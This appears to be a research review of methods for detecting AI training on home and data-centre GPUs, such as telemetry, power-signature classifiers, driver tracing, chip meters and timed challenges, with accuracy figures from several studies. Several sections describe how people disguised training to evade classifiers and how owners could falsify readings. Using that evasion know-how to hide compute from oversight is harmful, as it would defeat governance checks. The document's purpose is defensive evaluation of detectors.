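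If training had a range of intensities to itself, a detector could simply look for that range. Rahman and Tajdari tested this idea on an H100 with 286 configurations of neural networks that were not training:

| Type of work | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Language models reading prompts | 115 |
| Image recognition with convolutional networks | 95 |
| Language models writing replies | 30 |
| Image recognition with vision transformers | 19 |
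| Models with coarser number formats | 18 |
| Forward passes of a training program, without the rest of the step | 9 |

Of these, 101 (35.3 percent) fell inside the training range. GPT-2 models reading prompts at 32 bits matched the intensity of training almost exactly. Convolutional networks entered the range as they processed more images at once, and vision transformers were in it even when processing one image. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a detector has to track how the readings change over time.

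Rahman and Tajdari deliberately looked for difficult cases, so the 35.3 percent doesn't estimate the rate of false alarms in everyday use. All 286 configurations were inference, so the experiment doesn't show where games, renderers or simulations would fall. The training runs used for comparison calculated with 32-bit numbers, while mixed-precision training mostly uses 16-bit numbers. Halving the size of the numbers roughly doubles the intensity, so mixed-precision training would shift the boundaries of the range.

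The overlap should still exist on a gaming card, since intensity depends mainly on the program. But the ridge point varies by GPU, and *KernelSight-LM* notes that the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another. NVML doesn't report intensity, so Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses average power and utilization as a rough substitute.

A chatbot resembles training more closely while reading a prompt than while writing its reply. Reading processes many tokens at once and is compute-bound, as training mostly is, whereas writing is memory-bound. Kimpson recorded both phases on an H200 and applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One, which the pair had strengthened against disguised training, labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 percent of them but missed one of the disguised training runs entirely.

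Chatting with a local model at home mostly produces short bursts of prompt processing and long stretches of text generation. Image generation is probably harder to tell from training, because it runs the same large network dozens of times for each picture, and each run processes the whole image at once. Generating a few hundred pictures overnight would keep the graphics card busy for hours with regular, compute-heavy passes.

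### Rhythm and power

In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, current stays fairly even during each forward and backward pass, while the optimizer update, which inference lacks, causes a short, deep dip.

The update moves a lot of data for very little arithmetic. For each parameter, Adam reads the 2-byte gradient and 12 bytes of 32-bit values, does about 15 operations, and writes back the 12 bytes and a new 2-byte parameter. With 28 bytes moved in total, this is about 0.5 FLOP per byte, hundreds of times less than for the large matrix products in the forward and backward passes. The matrix units are idle and the ordinary cores spend most of their time waiting for memory, so the chip draws less power.

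Gargiulo and Kulp did not measure memory traffic, but the measurements in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* fit this explanation. On an L40S, another data-centre card, sustained matrix multiplication drew 349 watts and a memory-bound program drew 237, about a third less. NVML showed 100 percent utilization in both cases, so the two programs could not be told apart by utilization alone. The memory-bound program was RowHammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses the same memory cells to corrupt neighbouring ones. Because RowHammer is not an optimizer, the comparison supports the explanation but can't be used to predict how far power would dip during an optimizer step.

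The length of the dip depends on how many parameters the program updates. In full fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each update moves 28 bytes per parameter, or 42 GB in total. The memory of an RTX 5090 can transfer about 1.8 TB a second, so the update would take at least 23 milliseconds. Updating a 40-million-parameter adapter could take as little as 0.6 milliseconds.

Actual LoRA updates seem to take much longer than that. When Gargiulo and Kulp hid LoRA training among inference, the update took about 50 milliseconds, or 1 percent of a five-second recording, on a card with much faster memory than the RTX 5090. Memory speed can hardly explain such a long dip. More likely, the card has to wait between the many short operations that update an adapter's small matrices. If so, the length of the dip on a home PC would also depend on the PC's processor and software, and a more efficient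 optimizer could shorten it.

Power draw also dips when a card is briefly idle, so Gargiulo and Kulp added a check on the frequencies within the dip. During an update, most of the fluctuation in the current is below 10 kHz, while in an idle card it is mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz. These values come from one H200, and a gaming card with different power circuits might well produce different ones.

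A detector needs fast readings to find the dip. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry takes one reading a second, so it can't resolve rhythms shorter than two seconds, and Avinash's LoRA steps took only a third of a second. Such telemetry can pick up slower patterns, such as repeated passes over the training data or pauses in which the program tests the model or saves a copy. Kimpson and colleagues' method for data centres searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, so it would also miss Avinash's steps, which ran at about three a second.

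Some training is slower because a program on a card with little memory often adds up the gradients of several small batches before each update. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings of three larger models, this cycle took between 1.06 and 1.24 seconds. A small image classifier can run dozens of steps a second, so no single speed is typical of training.

A game's workload repeats with each frame it draws. At 60 frames a second, each frame takes 16.7 milliseconds, during which the card draws shadows, surfaces, lighting and effects, each with a different balance of arithmetic and memory use. If the game limits its frame rate, the card also waits at the end of each frame, which would add a regular dip in activity. The time per frame changes with the scene, and play stops for menus and loading screens. A training run, by contrast, can go through thousands of similar steps without a break.

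This contrast is inferred from how games work, since neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson recorded a game. *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024) found recognizable power patterns for video rendering, matrix multiplication and image-recognition networks, but excluded games to keep conditions controlled. Gargiulo and Kulp could separate the phases of training most clearly at frequencies below 200 Hz, a range that includes the frame rates of most games. A detector that relied on those frequencies might therefore confuse games with training.

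Offline rendering, as in Blender, can keep a graphics card fully busy for hours. Rendering an animation adds a slow cycle of work and pauses, because the program loads, computes and saves one frame after another. In readings taken once a second, these pauses could look like those of a training program that stops to save its model.

Of these workloads, simulations may be the closest to training in how regularly they repeat. A molecular simulation alternates between computing forces and moving atoms, often millions of times. Moving the atoms takes little arithmetic per byte, much like an optimizer update, although the data are usually far smaller than a language model. If a simulation doesn't use the matrix units, a detector that can read their activity counters could still distinguish it from training.

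Kimpson and colleagues warn that their method detects a regular schedule, not training itself. A program that repeats some other calculation, or sends requests to a finished model at fixed intervals, can trigger a false detection. The hardware can also produce a rhythm within the range that the method searches. On their A100, the card's power management caused a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied.

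In the table below, M marks entries based on measurements, mostly on data-centre cards, and I marks entries inferred from arithmetic or from how the programs work.

| Trace | Full training | LoRA on one card | Inference | Games | Offline rendering | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | About 16 bytes per parameter (I) | Mostly frozen weights (M) | Mostly weights (I) | Textures and geometry, changing during play (I) | Scene data, fairly steady (I) | Grids or particles, fairly steady (I) |
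| Gradient traffic between cards | Up to 280 GB per step for 70 billion parameters, none on one card (I) | None (I) | None (I) | None (I) | None (I) | None, though other data may travel (I) |
| Matrix units | Heavy use (M) | Heavy use (I) | Heavy use (M) | Mainly for AI upscaling and similar functions (I) | Mainly for AI denoising (I) | Depends on the program (I) |
| Arithmetic intensity | High, except in the update (I) | High, except in the update (I) | Overlaps with training in 101 of 286 difficult cases (M) | Varies within each frame (I) | Varies with the scene (I) | Low to high (I) |
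| Rhythm | Repeated steps (M) | Repeated steps (M) | Single tokens or whole batches (M) | Frames, often 60 or more a second (I) | Frames lasting seconds or minutes (I) | Regular time steps (I) |
| Dip from the optimizer update | Yes (M) | Yes, but shorter (M) | No (M) | No, but waits between frames may look similar (I) | No, but pauses between frames may look similar (I) | No, but memory-bound phases may look similar (I) |

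## What the operating system, driver, chip and outside sensors can see

No single source gives access to all of these traces. The operating system can list the running programs but has little information about what happens inside the graphics card. A probe on the card's power cable can record the dip in power from an optimizer update, but it can't identify the program responsible. The layers also differ in who controls them. On a home PC, the person a detector would monitor usually has the administrator password.

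### Identity and behaviour

A detector can recognize a program by its process name, the libraries it loads and the types of file it opens. At half past eight, the PC from the opening example would be running a process named after the game. An hour later, it would probably be running one called "python" that had loaded PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, and opened a folder of model files.

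Names are easy to check, and few people would confuse these with a game's, but they don't show whether the program is training, because PyTorch also runs finished models, often from the same files. A library written for LoRA would be stronger evidence, although people also load such libraries to chat with a model they have already fine-tuned. Names also don't help identify a program that isn't on any list, such as one the owner wrote last week.

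The alternative is to recognize a program by its power draw, memory use and timing. This works on unknown programs but produces more errors, because different programs can behave alike.

Identity reveals more about the user than behavioural readings do. A list of programs and files shows which games someone plays, which bank they use and perhaps, from a file name, which illness they have. Behavioural readings contain none of this, but nine a second come to 32,400 an hour, and a month of them would still show when someone uses the computer and roughly what for.

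### The operating system

Windows Task Manager already shows how busy each program keeps the graphics card, how much graphics memory it takes and which part of the card it uses, such as the part for 3D drawing or for video. This information would usually distinguish a game from fine-tuning, but not fine-tuning from a local chatbot.

Linux offers more detail. In *eBPF Tutorial by Example*, the developer 云微 uses reporting points in the graphics drivers to record each job and memory allocation with a timestamp in nanoseconds. These points work with drivers for Intel and AMD cards and with Nouveau, a community-written driver for NVIDIA cards. The tutorial does this with eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the running core of the operating system. Linux checks each program for safety, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs.

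*Fingeprinting GPU workloads with eBPF* (Gogela, 2025), a conference talk from the security company Trend Micro, uses eBPF to record which functions in NVIDIA's driver a program calls, in what order, how often and when. It turns this record into a fingerprint of the workload. According to the abstract, the fingerprints are reproducible and identify training, inference and cryptocurrency mining with high accuracy. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't mention games, so the claim is hard to assess.

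It is at least plausible that the pattern of work a program requests could distinguish training from chatbot use. A training program sets up its memory and then requests the same work thousands of times, while a chatbot waits for its user between replies. Overnight image generation would be harder to distinguish from training.

This kind of tracing records only the computer's side of its exchange with the graphics card. *Extending eBPF to GPU Device Contexts* (2025), another talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, reports that such tools provide little information about what happens inside a running GPU program. They would therefore not record the drop in power during an optimizer update.

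Grcevski (2025), in *Auto-Instrumentation for GPU Performance using eBPF*, traces calls to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, including every launch of a GPU program and every memory allocation. An administrator can turn on tracing after training has started, so a detector could leave it off until a program's GPU use looked suspicious. The calls contain no text or pictures, but call patterns detailed enough to identify training might also identify individual games.

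### The driver

The driver passes work to the card and also collects the card's readings. Rahman and Tajdari's nine NVML readings are:

- how busy the processors are
- how busy the memory is
- how much memory is in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processors and of the memory (two readings)
- PCIe traffic in each direction (two readings)

NVIDIA cards have provided these measurements since the Pascal generation of 2016. Rahman and Tajdari found that reading them once a second didn't measurably slow the work. AMD and Intel cards need other software, and Rahman and Tajdari didn't test either brand.

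Profiling tools give much more detail but slow programs down far more. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool for finding out why a GPU program is slow. Rahman and Tajdari report that *Wave* reads 24 counters for each routine that runs on the card, identifies types of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, and makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long. Avinash's 58 minutes of fine-tuning would take about 13 to 52 hours, and no one would leave such a tool running during a game. Gaming cards do have these counters, since the project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, lists the RTX 4090 and RTX 5080 among the cards tested.

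Most of this slowdown comes from measuring everything. In *Penrose*, McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) put the slowdown from full profiling at 2 to 10 times. Their system measures only a small sample of routines, and they report an average slowdown of 0.045 percent. They designed it to show chip makers how people use their cards, but it also identifies applications.

The driver receives the code of every routine that an application sends to the card. *Penrose* computes a hash of each routine's code, a short number that is the same whenever the code is the same. It then records the order in which the routines run and condenses each stretch of the sequence into a signature. Similar sequences give similar signatures, and the system treats two sequences as the same application when their similarity is above 0.85. It recognizes an application by its code, so renaming a file makes no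 difference.

The research was not designed to detect training, but a backward pass runs routines that inference doesn't need, so the sequences should differ. A popular fine-tuning program might become recognizable after a few people had run it on the same type of card. But a new version of the software could change the hashes, so a list of known signatures would need constant updating.

Sparse sampling normally depends on having many users. If each run samples one routine in N, the chance that at least one of u runs captures a particular routine is

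1 − (1 − 1/N)^u.

With N = 100, a single run has a 1 percent chance of capturing a given routine, and a thousand runs make capture almost certain. But a training run repeats the same routines at every step. Over Avinash's 10,500 steps, the same sampling rate would capture each routine about 105 times, so one PC might provide enough data on its own.

McDougall and colleagues consider it a privacy violation to send the names of routines and applications in plain text. *Penrose* is voluntary, encrypts the measurements and sends them through the anonymity network Tor, so the chip maker gets totals for a whole population. A detector that had to report which PC was training would give up that anonymity.

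### Firmware and the chip

The firmware, the manufacturer's software on the card, runs below the driver. The chip could in principle count every operation it performs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and data traffic. NVIDIA built them for debugging. Monfared and colleagues warn that someone with full control of the computer can reset or falsify counters like these.

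*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes two designs that would be harder to manipulate. One spreads small security blocks across the chip. Each block reduces an allowance as the chip computes and needs a valid licence to continue. Using 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would take about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors. The other design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors all instructions and data going in and out. Nobody has published how much this monitoring would slow computation.

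Neither design has a working prototype. The same paper cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and another 4 years before enough chips would have such a mechanism. Gaming cards already in people's homes would still lack it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the amount of compute, the configuration of a cluster and its location as things that chips could report, but leaves open how to build this. Of these, only the amount of compute would reveal much about a PC with one card.

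Monfared and colleagues found no trustworthy usage monitoring on any current commercial GPU, and even the H100 has no sealed log. Gaming cards therefore keep no record of past work that an outsider could rely on. Even a reliable count of operations wouldn't be enough to tell whether a card had been used for training.

### Outside sensors

A sensor outside the card does not rely on the card's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field around a wire, to an H200's power cable. They recorded ten million readings a second but found that keeping only one in 256 barely affected their classifier. That leaves about 39,000 a second, slightly fewer than an ordinary PC sound card takes, so the electronics might not have to be expensive.

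Installing the probe is harder. In a desktop PC, the graphics card's power cable is inside the case, and the card also draws some power through its slot, which the probe would not measure. A laptop has no separate power cable for its graphics chip. The pair expect that a regulator would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site, which is conceivable for a data centre but not for millions of homes.

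A wall meter is much easier to install. Rahman and Tajdari plugged their RTX 5080 desktop into a consumer smart plug to check NVML's power readings in 49 workloads. The plug measures the power used by the whole computer, including the processor and fans. A household electricity meter is even less specific, because it combines the PC's electricity use with that of other appliances, such as the oven and washing machine.

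Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation even a perfect power meter could miss. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the number format, the values, the location of the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator can influence. If the operator declares some of the work, the hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity, can be at most

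(h × (r_high − r_low) + s) / r_hidden.

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might need, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden one might need. The term s covers uncertainty about fans and other overhead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that declared work uses half the capacity at 1 to 1.5 units of energy per operation, hidden work uses at least 0.5 units per operation, and s is zero. Hidden work could then use half the machine's capacity and still be consistent with the meter reading. Hidden work is also limited to the time that the declared work leaves free.

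In the worst case on A100 cards, hidden work could reach 1.16 times what the card could do in the entire period in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. The limit fell to 0.059 only when the verifier had extra information and powers, such as the ability to repeat the declared work under the same conditions. A wall meter would give a weaker limit at home, where no one declares how many operations a game will take. These figures cover only the amount of computation, and a fast current probe may still recognize its type.

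### Who controls the readings

Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of people who might hide training. A cloud customer rents a GPU but doesn't control the operating system underneath, so the cloud company can take its own readings. A hardware operator, such as the owner of a home PC, controls all the software on the machine. Any reading that passes through that software can be false, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving the classifier can't fix this.

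For hardware operators, Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on three guarantees that the hardware would have to provide:

- Tamper-resistant readings: the monitor gets its values from a part of the card that the owner can't alter.
- An authenticated channel: the card signs the readings with a key built into the hardware and includes a fresh number from the verifier, so that nobody can substitute other readings or reuse old ones.
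- Verified monitoring software: the hardware confirms that the monitor, including its classifier, is the approved version.

Kimpson and colleagues state that neither the tamper-resistant readings nor verified monitoring firmware exists yet.

A card maker could build the first two guarantees into the card without changing the rest of the PC. The third is more intrusive if the monitor runs on the PC itself. Linux users can change and rebuild their operating system, and NVIDIA has published the source code of part of its Linux driver. A verifier would have to refuse every version it hadn't approved, including those changed only to fix a fault. Phones come closer to meeting this requirement, because an iPhone normally starts only system software that Apple has signed.

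Outside sensors also need some cooperation. Kimpson found that if the inspector's recordings of declared work include training, the monitor can later miss hidden training while raising no alarms on the declared work. Testing the monitor on a known training run exposes some of these failures but not all. On a home PC, the inspector would have to trust the owner or supervise the machine throughout the recording.

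### Timed challenges for untrusted machines

Monfared and colleagues assume that neither the computer nor its card can be trusted. Instead of requesting readings, a remote challenger sends the card a task, checks the answer and measures the delay. If the card is busy with other work, the answer comes late. They tested four kinds of task:

- In a hash puzzle, the card tries random inputs until one gives a result below a target. This occupies memory and the ordinary cores.
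- In a delay puzzle, the card squares a large number again and again. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra cores can't shorten the chain.
- In a matrix puzzle, the card multiplies large matrices on its matrix units.
- In a memory test, the card keeps a large block of random data in its own memory and computes a result from it at unpredictable times.

The time needed to solve a hash puzzle depends partly on luck. If the card tests R inputs a second and each succeeds with probability p, the average solving time is 1/(Rp), and individual times vary by about as much as the average. A program that took half the card's speed would double the average time, but a single late answer could also be due to bad luck. The researchers recommend using about 20 or more puzzles, since averaging over 20 reduces the random error to about 22 percent. Solving times for delay puzzles varied much less.

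The matrix puzzle used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. The challenger can check the claimed product without repeating the multiplication, by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results. Each round at least halves the chance of accepting a wrong answer. Five rounds reduce it to at most about 3 percent and take roughly a two-thousandth of the arithmetic of the full multiplication.

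The memory test gave the clearest result. On an H100 with a 60 GB block, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the computer's main memory than when it was in the card's own. A 72-billion-parameter language model needed so much memory that it displaced part of the block, which visibly slowed the answers.

A small fine-tuning run could fit beside that block. The H100 has 80 GB, so about 20 GB stayed free, while LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs under 5 GB, not counting activations. On an 8 GB RTX 4060, the block would have to fill more than 40 percent of the card's memory to leave too little room for that run, and the owner's games would have less memory as a result.

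None of the four tasks identifies what else the card is doing. In most of the tests, the card was also running a language model, which the researchers describe as inference, so the results don't show whether training would look different. A game would presumably delay the answers too. Combining the puzzles might help distinguish some games from AI work, since the delay puzzle responds to load on the ordinary cores and the matrix puzzle responds to load on the matrix units, but it probably wouldn't distinguish training from inference.

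Monfared and colleagues used only a T4 and an H100, both data-centre cards, and left thresholds and error rates to future work. The three puzzles raised power draw and noticeably slowed the language models, while the memory test added little overhead beyond the memory it used. At home, a missing answer would often mean only that the PC was switched off.

### What each method would require at home

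Using software already on the PC costs less and covers more machines than the other methods, but an owner with administrator rights can remove that software or change what it reports. Researchers have tried most of these methods only in data centres or laboratories, so the entries below are judgements about how they would work on privately owned computers.

| Method | Coverage | Cost | What the owner would have to accept | With an open operating system |
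|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program names and graphics use | Nearly all PCs | Very low | Disclosure of what they run | Owner can change or remove it |
| eBPF tracing of driver calls | Linux PCs | Low | A monitor with administrator rights | Owner can change or remove it |
| NVML readings | NVIDIA cards since 2016 | Very low | A constant record of activity | Owner can change or remove it |
| Full profiling | Recent NVIDIA cards | Work takes many times as long | An almost unusable PC | Owner can change or remove it |
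| Secure meter on the chip | None today | New chips and years of development | A card that reports on its owner | Could work with any system |
| Current probe | Desktops with a cable-powered card | Equipment and home visits | A sensor inside the case | Works with any system |
| Wall meter | Any PC that runs from the mains | A smart plug | A record of power use | Works with any system |
| Timed challenges | Untested on gaming cards | Electricity or graphics memory | Remote use of their card | Needs software that the owner agrees to run |

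Consent is simpler when the user and the administrator are different people. An employer or school that manages its own laptops can install monitoring software, and users without administrator rights can't normally remove it. These users are in much the same position as Rahman and Tajdari's cloud customers, so ordinary NVML readings could be useful without new hardware.

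## What classification experiments have found

A company that reads NVML values from its staff's laptops still needs a classifier to interpret them. Some of the earlier work on such classifiers came from supercomputing centres, whose operators wanted to know what their users were running to assign hardware more efficiently. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published recordings of 3,430 jobs from a cluster at MIT and invited other researchers to improve on their first results.

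One experiment tested whether classifiers could identify which of 26 kinds of neural network a job was training on NVIDIA V100 data-centre cards. The classifiers used a minute of readings from seven sensors, which reported utilization, memory use, temperature and power about nine times a second. The best classifier was right 93.02 percent of the time, while always guessing the most common network would have been right at most about 7 percent of the time. For this classifier, Tang and colleagues condensed the 3,780 readings from each job into 28 numbers, which measured how much each sensor's readings varied and how strongly each pair of sensors' readings rose and fell together.

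One classification method reached 93.02 percent accuracy on a minute from the middle of each job but only 81.80 percent on the first minute. A suggested explanation is that programs start by loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for every neural network. If that is right, a three-minute fine-tuning run on a home PC would be harder to identify than an overnight one, because the startup phase makes up a larger share of it.

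Every labelled job in the collection was a training job, so a classifier built from it can distinguish the 26 networks but would also label a game as one of them. The 93 percent may also be too high. Many jobs ran on several cards, and the team counted each card's recording separately, which produced more than 17,000 recordings. They don't mention keeping all the recordings from one job together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, some test recordings were nearly copies of ones the classifier had been trained on.

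### Nine types of graphics card

Rahman and Tajdari recorded the kinds of work that the MIT data lacked. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine NVIDIA models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200 data-centre chip:

| Type of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Supervised training, such as image recognition | 180 |
| Training on several cards, each with a copy of the model | 72 |
| Training with the model divided among cards | 152 |
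| LoRA fine-tuning | 42 |
| Disguised training | 421 |
| Inference with language models | 264 |
| Inference with image-recognition models | 49 |
| Other inference, such as speech recognition and image generation | 39 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 |
| Idle card | 34 |
| Other non-AI work | 14 |

LoRA, the most practical way to train a language model on a home PC, accounted for fewer than a tenth of the 446 undisguised training runs. The 185 non-AI runs came from only 16 or 19 distinct programs (the paper gives both figures). The runs were also short, averaging just under three minutes.

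The classifier works on 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds. For each window, software calculates 166 features from the nine NVML readings. Most are simple statistics, 13 for each reading, such as the average, spread and highest value. Another 15 compare utilization, power and memory use with their own values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier. If a program pauses every ten seconds to save its model, power at any moment will resemble power ten seconds before, which gives a high value for the 10-second power feature. The remaining 34 include power relative to utilization, the share of time that the card is idle and how its memory fills up.

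A random forest of 400 decision trees uses these features to label each window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. The software builds each tree from a random selection of the data, so the trees make different mistakes, and averaging their results gives a probability of training. Tang and colleagues also got their best result with a random forest.

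Simpler methods did worse. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results, was right 89.81 percent of the time, compared with 98.21 percent for the forest. This is probably because one feature often can't identify the workload without the others. For example, steady, high power could come from training if the card's memory is full of a model's values, or from mining if the memory is nearly empty.

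For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari propose running two forests in sequence. The first uses all the features to classify the work as AI or not. If it is AI, the second classifies it as training or inference without using absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed, so that it can't memorize how many watts a particular model draws on a particular card.

### What the 98.2 percent covers

To measure accuracy, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained the forest on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested it on every group. They kept all windows from one run in the same group, which matters because neighbouring windows share half their readings.

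The average accuracy was 98.21 percent. Shorter windows barely changed it, and five-second windows, which hold only five values of each reading, still gave 98.15 percent. A detector based on NVML could therefore flag a program within seconds.

Rahman and Tajdari's test must have included disguised training, although they introduce its 98.21 percent accuracy as a baseline for undisguised work. The figure was calculated from 1,396 runs, and only 983 would remain without the 421 disguised ones. The abstract also describes the accuracy as covering the whole collection. The detection rate of 98.9 percent and the false-positive rate of 3.06 percent therefore come from a collection in which almost half of the training runs were disguised.

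That could explain some missed training but not the false positives, because every disguised run is training and so cannot produce one. Elsewhere in the paper, Rahman and Tajdari say that a classifier trained on data from all nine models labels new, undisguised runs with 100 percent accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with false positives in 3 percent of windows. They may have scored whole runs in one case and single windows in the other. Learning from disguised training may also have made the forest more likely to flag ordinary work. Kimpson's test of Gargiulo and Kulp's strengthened classifier suggests that this can happen, since that classifier flagged every recording of a language model reading prompts.

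On a home PC, a new window every 15 seconds makes 240 an hour, so a false positive rate of 3.06 percent would produce about seven false flags an hour. These would probably be spread unevenly across users. If a particular renderer resembles training, its user might get flags all evening, while someone who only browses the web might never get one.

### Programs and cards the classifier has not met

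Random groups make a fairly easy test. If the 36 rendering and video runs are spread over five groups, the forest will usually have trained on other runs of the same program it is tested on. Leave-one-out testing is stricter because it trains the classifier without any examples of one kind, tests it on that kind alone, and repeats this for each kind.

Rahman and Tajdari got an average accuracy of 97.6 percent on undisguised work when they left one program at a time out of training. Of their results, this is the closest to the case of a home PC with a newly installed program. But the average could hide complete failures, because they had only about 90 undisguised workloads. Total failure on two of them and perfect results on the rest would give almost the same figure.

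They also left out one type of card at a time. The table compares this with classifiers that learned from one card and faced new work on the same card:

| Card tested | Classifier built from the same card | Classifier built from the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4050 Laptop | 95.14% | 100% |
| RTX 5080 | 99.93% | 100% |
| RTX 5090 | 97.57% | 100% |
| Six data-centre models | 99.43–100% | 99.4–100% |

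The laptop had the worst result with a classifier trained on its own data, and a perfect result with one trained with data from other cards. If both results cover the same kinds of runs, the laptop's readings were clear enough to classify, and the first classifier had too few examples to learn from.

Classifiers trained on data from a single type of card often failed on other types. When trained on one data-centre card, they still scored above 90 percent on other data-centre cards. Classifiers trained on a consumer card often scored below 50 percent on data-centre cards, and results were also weaker when they were tested on a different consumer card.

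A classifier trained on one card can fail on another if it learns a power threshold that only suits the first. Suppose inference on a laptop card draws up to 60 watts and training draws about 80. A decision tree trained on that card could separate the two with a threshold of 70 watts. On an H100, which can draw several hundred watts, most work is above 70, so the tree would label nearly everything as training. Training on data from both cards helps because no single wattage separates the classes, so the classifier has to use features that work on both, such as how regularly power rises and falls.

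Rahman and Tajdari consider it irrelevant to governance that a classifier trained on a single card works poorly on others, because a regulator could collect readings from many card models. A company that wanted to monitor gaming cards could do the same. It might not need readings from every card on sale, since data from eight varied models was enough for a classifier to work on the ninth.

When the classifier was tested on the RTX 5080, which had been left out of its training data, it had usually already learned from the same programs on other cards. The 100 percent result therefore applies to familiar programs on an unfamiliar card. A home PC could easily have both an unfamiliar card and an unfamiliar program, and neither test covers that combination.

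The smart plug on the RTX 5080 desktop provided a check on the readings themselves. Over 13 ordinary workloads, including idling, the best fit was

wall power = 0.97 × NVML power + 76 watts.

On the fitted line, a rise of 100 watts in the NVML reading corresponded to a rise of about 97 watts at the wall. The line's constant term, 76 watts, covers the rest of the computer. Single readings differed from the line by about 38 watts, so a wall meter could miss small changes in the card's power.

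Some consumer cards may not provide a power reading, as Avinash found with the RTX 4060. At least 20 of the classifier's 166 features depend on power, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test how well the classifier works without them.

### Detection rates for disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they wrote 20 families of programs that disguised training as other work, and after each round they trained the classifier on the new examples. Once it had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every further run that used that disguise.

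A further test left one family of disguised training at a time out of the classifier's training data, to imitate an opponent with a new method of disguise. The detection rate averaged 95.2 percent when the people disguising the training had no access to the classifier, and 92.2 percent when the average also included those who could study how it worked. The average was below 90 percent for five of the 20 families, with a low of 42.6 percent for one that involved LoRA. Detection rates for disguised training on several graphics cards were at least 99.6 percent.

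A classifier trained without disguised examples was much less reliable, and in one family it detected nothing. A classifier that performs well on undisguised gaming and fine-tuning could therefore still miss training that an owner tries to hide. Most home users have no reason to disguise anything, so false positives on ordinary work would matter more for them.

### Current measurements from one card

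Gargiulo and Kulp used their current probe to record 17 language models running on a single H200. For each model, they made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three forms of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that adds up gradients over several batches before each update. They also recorded each of 25 non-AI workloads ten times, for a total of 930 five-second recordings.

Their random forest uses 30 features, 22 of which describe how the fluctuations in current are distributed over different frequencies. The other eight describe the pattern over time, such as how often the current switches between active and quiet. None of the features depends on the absolute strength of the signal, which may help the classifier work on cards that draw less power, but they had only one card and couldn't test this.

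The forest was 97 percent accurate on unfamiliar models, compared with 55 percent for always answering "training". The pair also report a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955. An F1 score combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1, and the macro average gives each of the three classes the same weight, however many recordings it has.

Accuracy was still 94.6 percent at the lowest sampling rate tested, but 92.1 percent at twice that rate. Accuracy therefore didn't decline smoothly as the sampling rate fell, and small differences between rates probably mean little.

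Telling training from inference was harder in this test than it should be on a home computer. All the inference recordings show models processing whole texts at once, with the same batch size as in training, whereas a chatbot writing replies for one person should be easier to distinguish from training. Telling AI from other workloads was easier than in home use, because the non-AI workloads were mostly short, simple operations that the card repeated throughout the recording, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and multiplying matrices. None was a complete program with menus, loading screens and changing demands.

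The pair then disguised training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. In three of four cases, a forest trained on three of the disguises detected the fourth at least 99 percent of the time. In the remaining case, which involved LoRA, it detected 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule for brief dips in current raised this to at least 98 percent. The pair set the rule's threshold so that it caused no false alarms on the ordinary recordings, but it caused a few when they set it on some of these recordings and tested it on others. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent on the four models for which the pair give figures.

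### Checking declared work

Both classifiers are supervised, meaning they learn from labelled examples. Their developers have to collect examples of training and of other work that the classifier should not flag. Kimpson's check against declared work does not need to learn from examples of training.

The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text with one small language model. Software fits an isolation forest to recordings of all three. An isolation forest measures how unusual a recording is by cutting the data at random points until each example stands alone. If nine values lie between 10 and 12 and one is 50, a random cut between 10 and 50 separates the 50 from the rest 95 percent of the time. The other nine values take many more cuts to isolate. A recording that needs few cuts gets a high score, meaning it is unusual.

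To set the inspector's threshold, Kimpson scored a second set of recordings of declared work and chose the value that 5 percent of them exceeded. The monitor checks a five-second window every second and raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold, so that a single odd moment doesn't trigger it.

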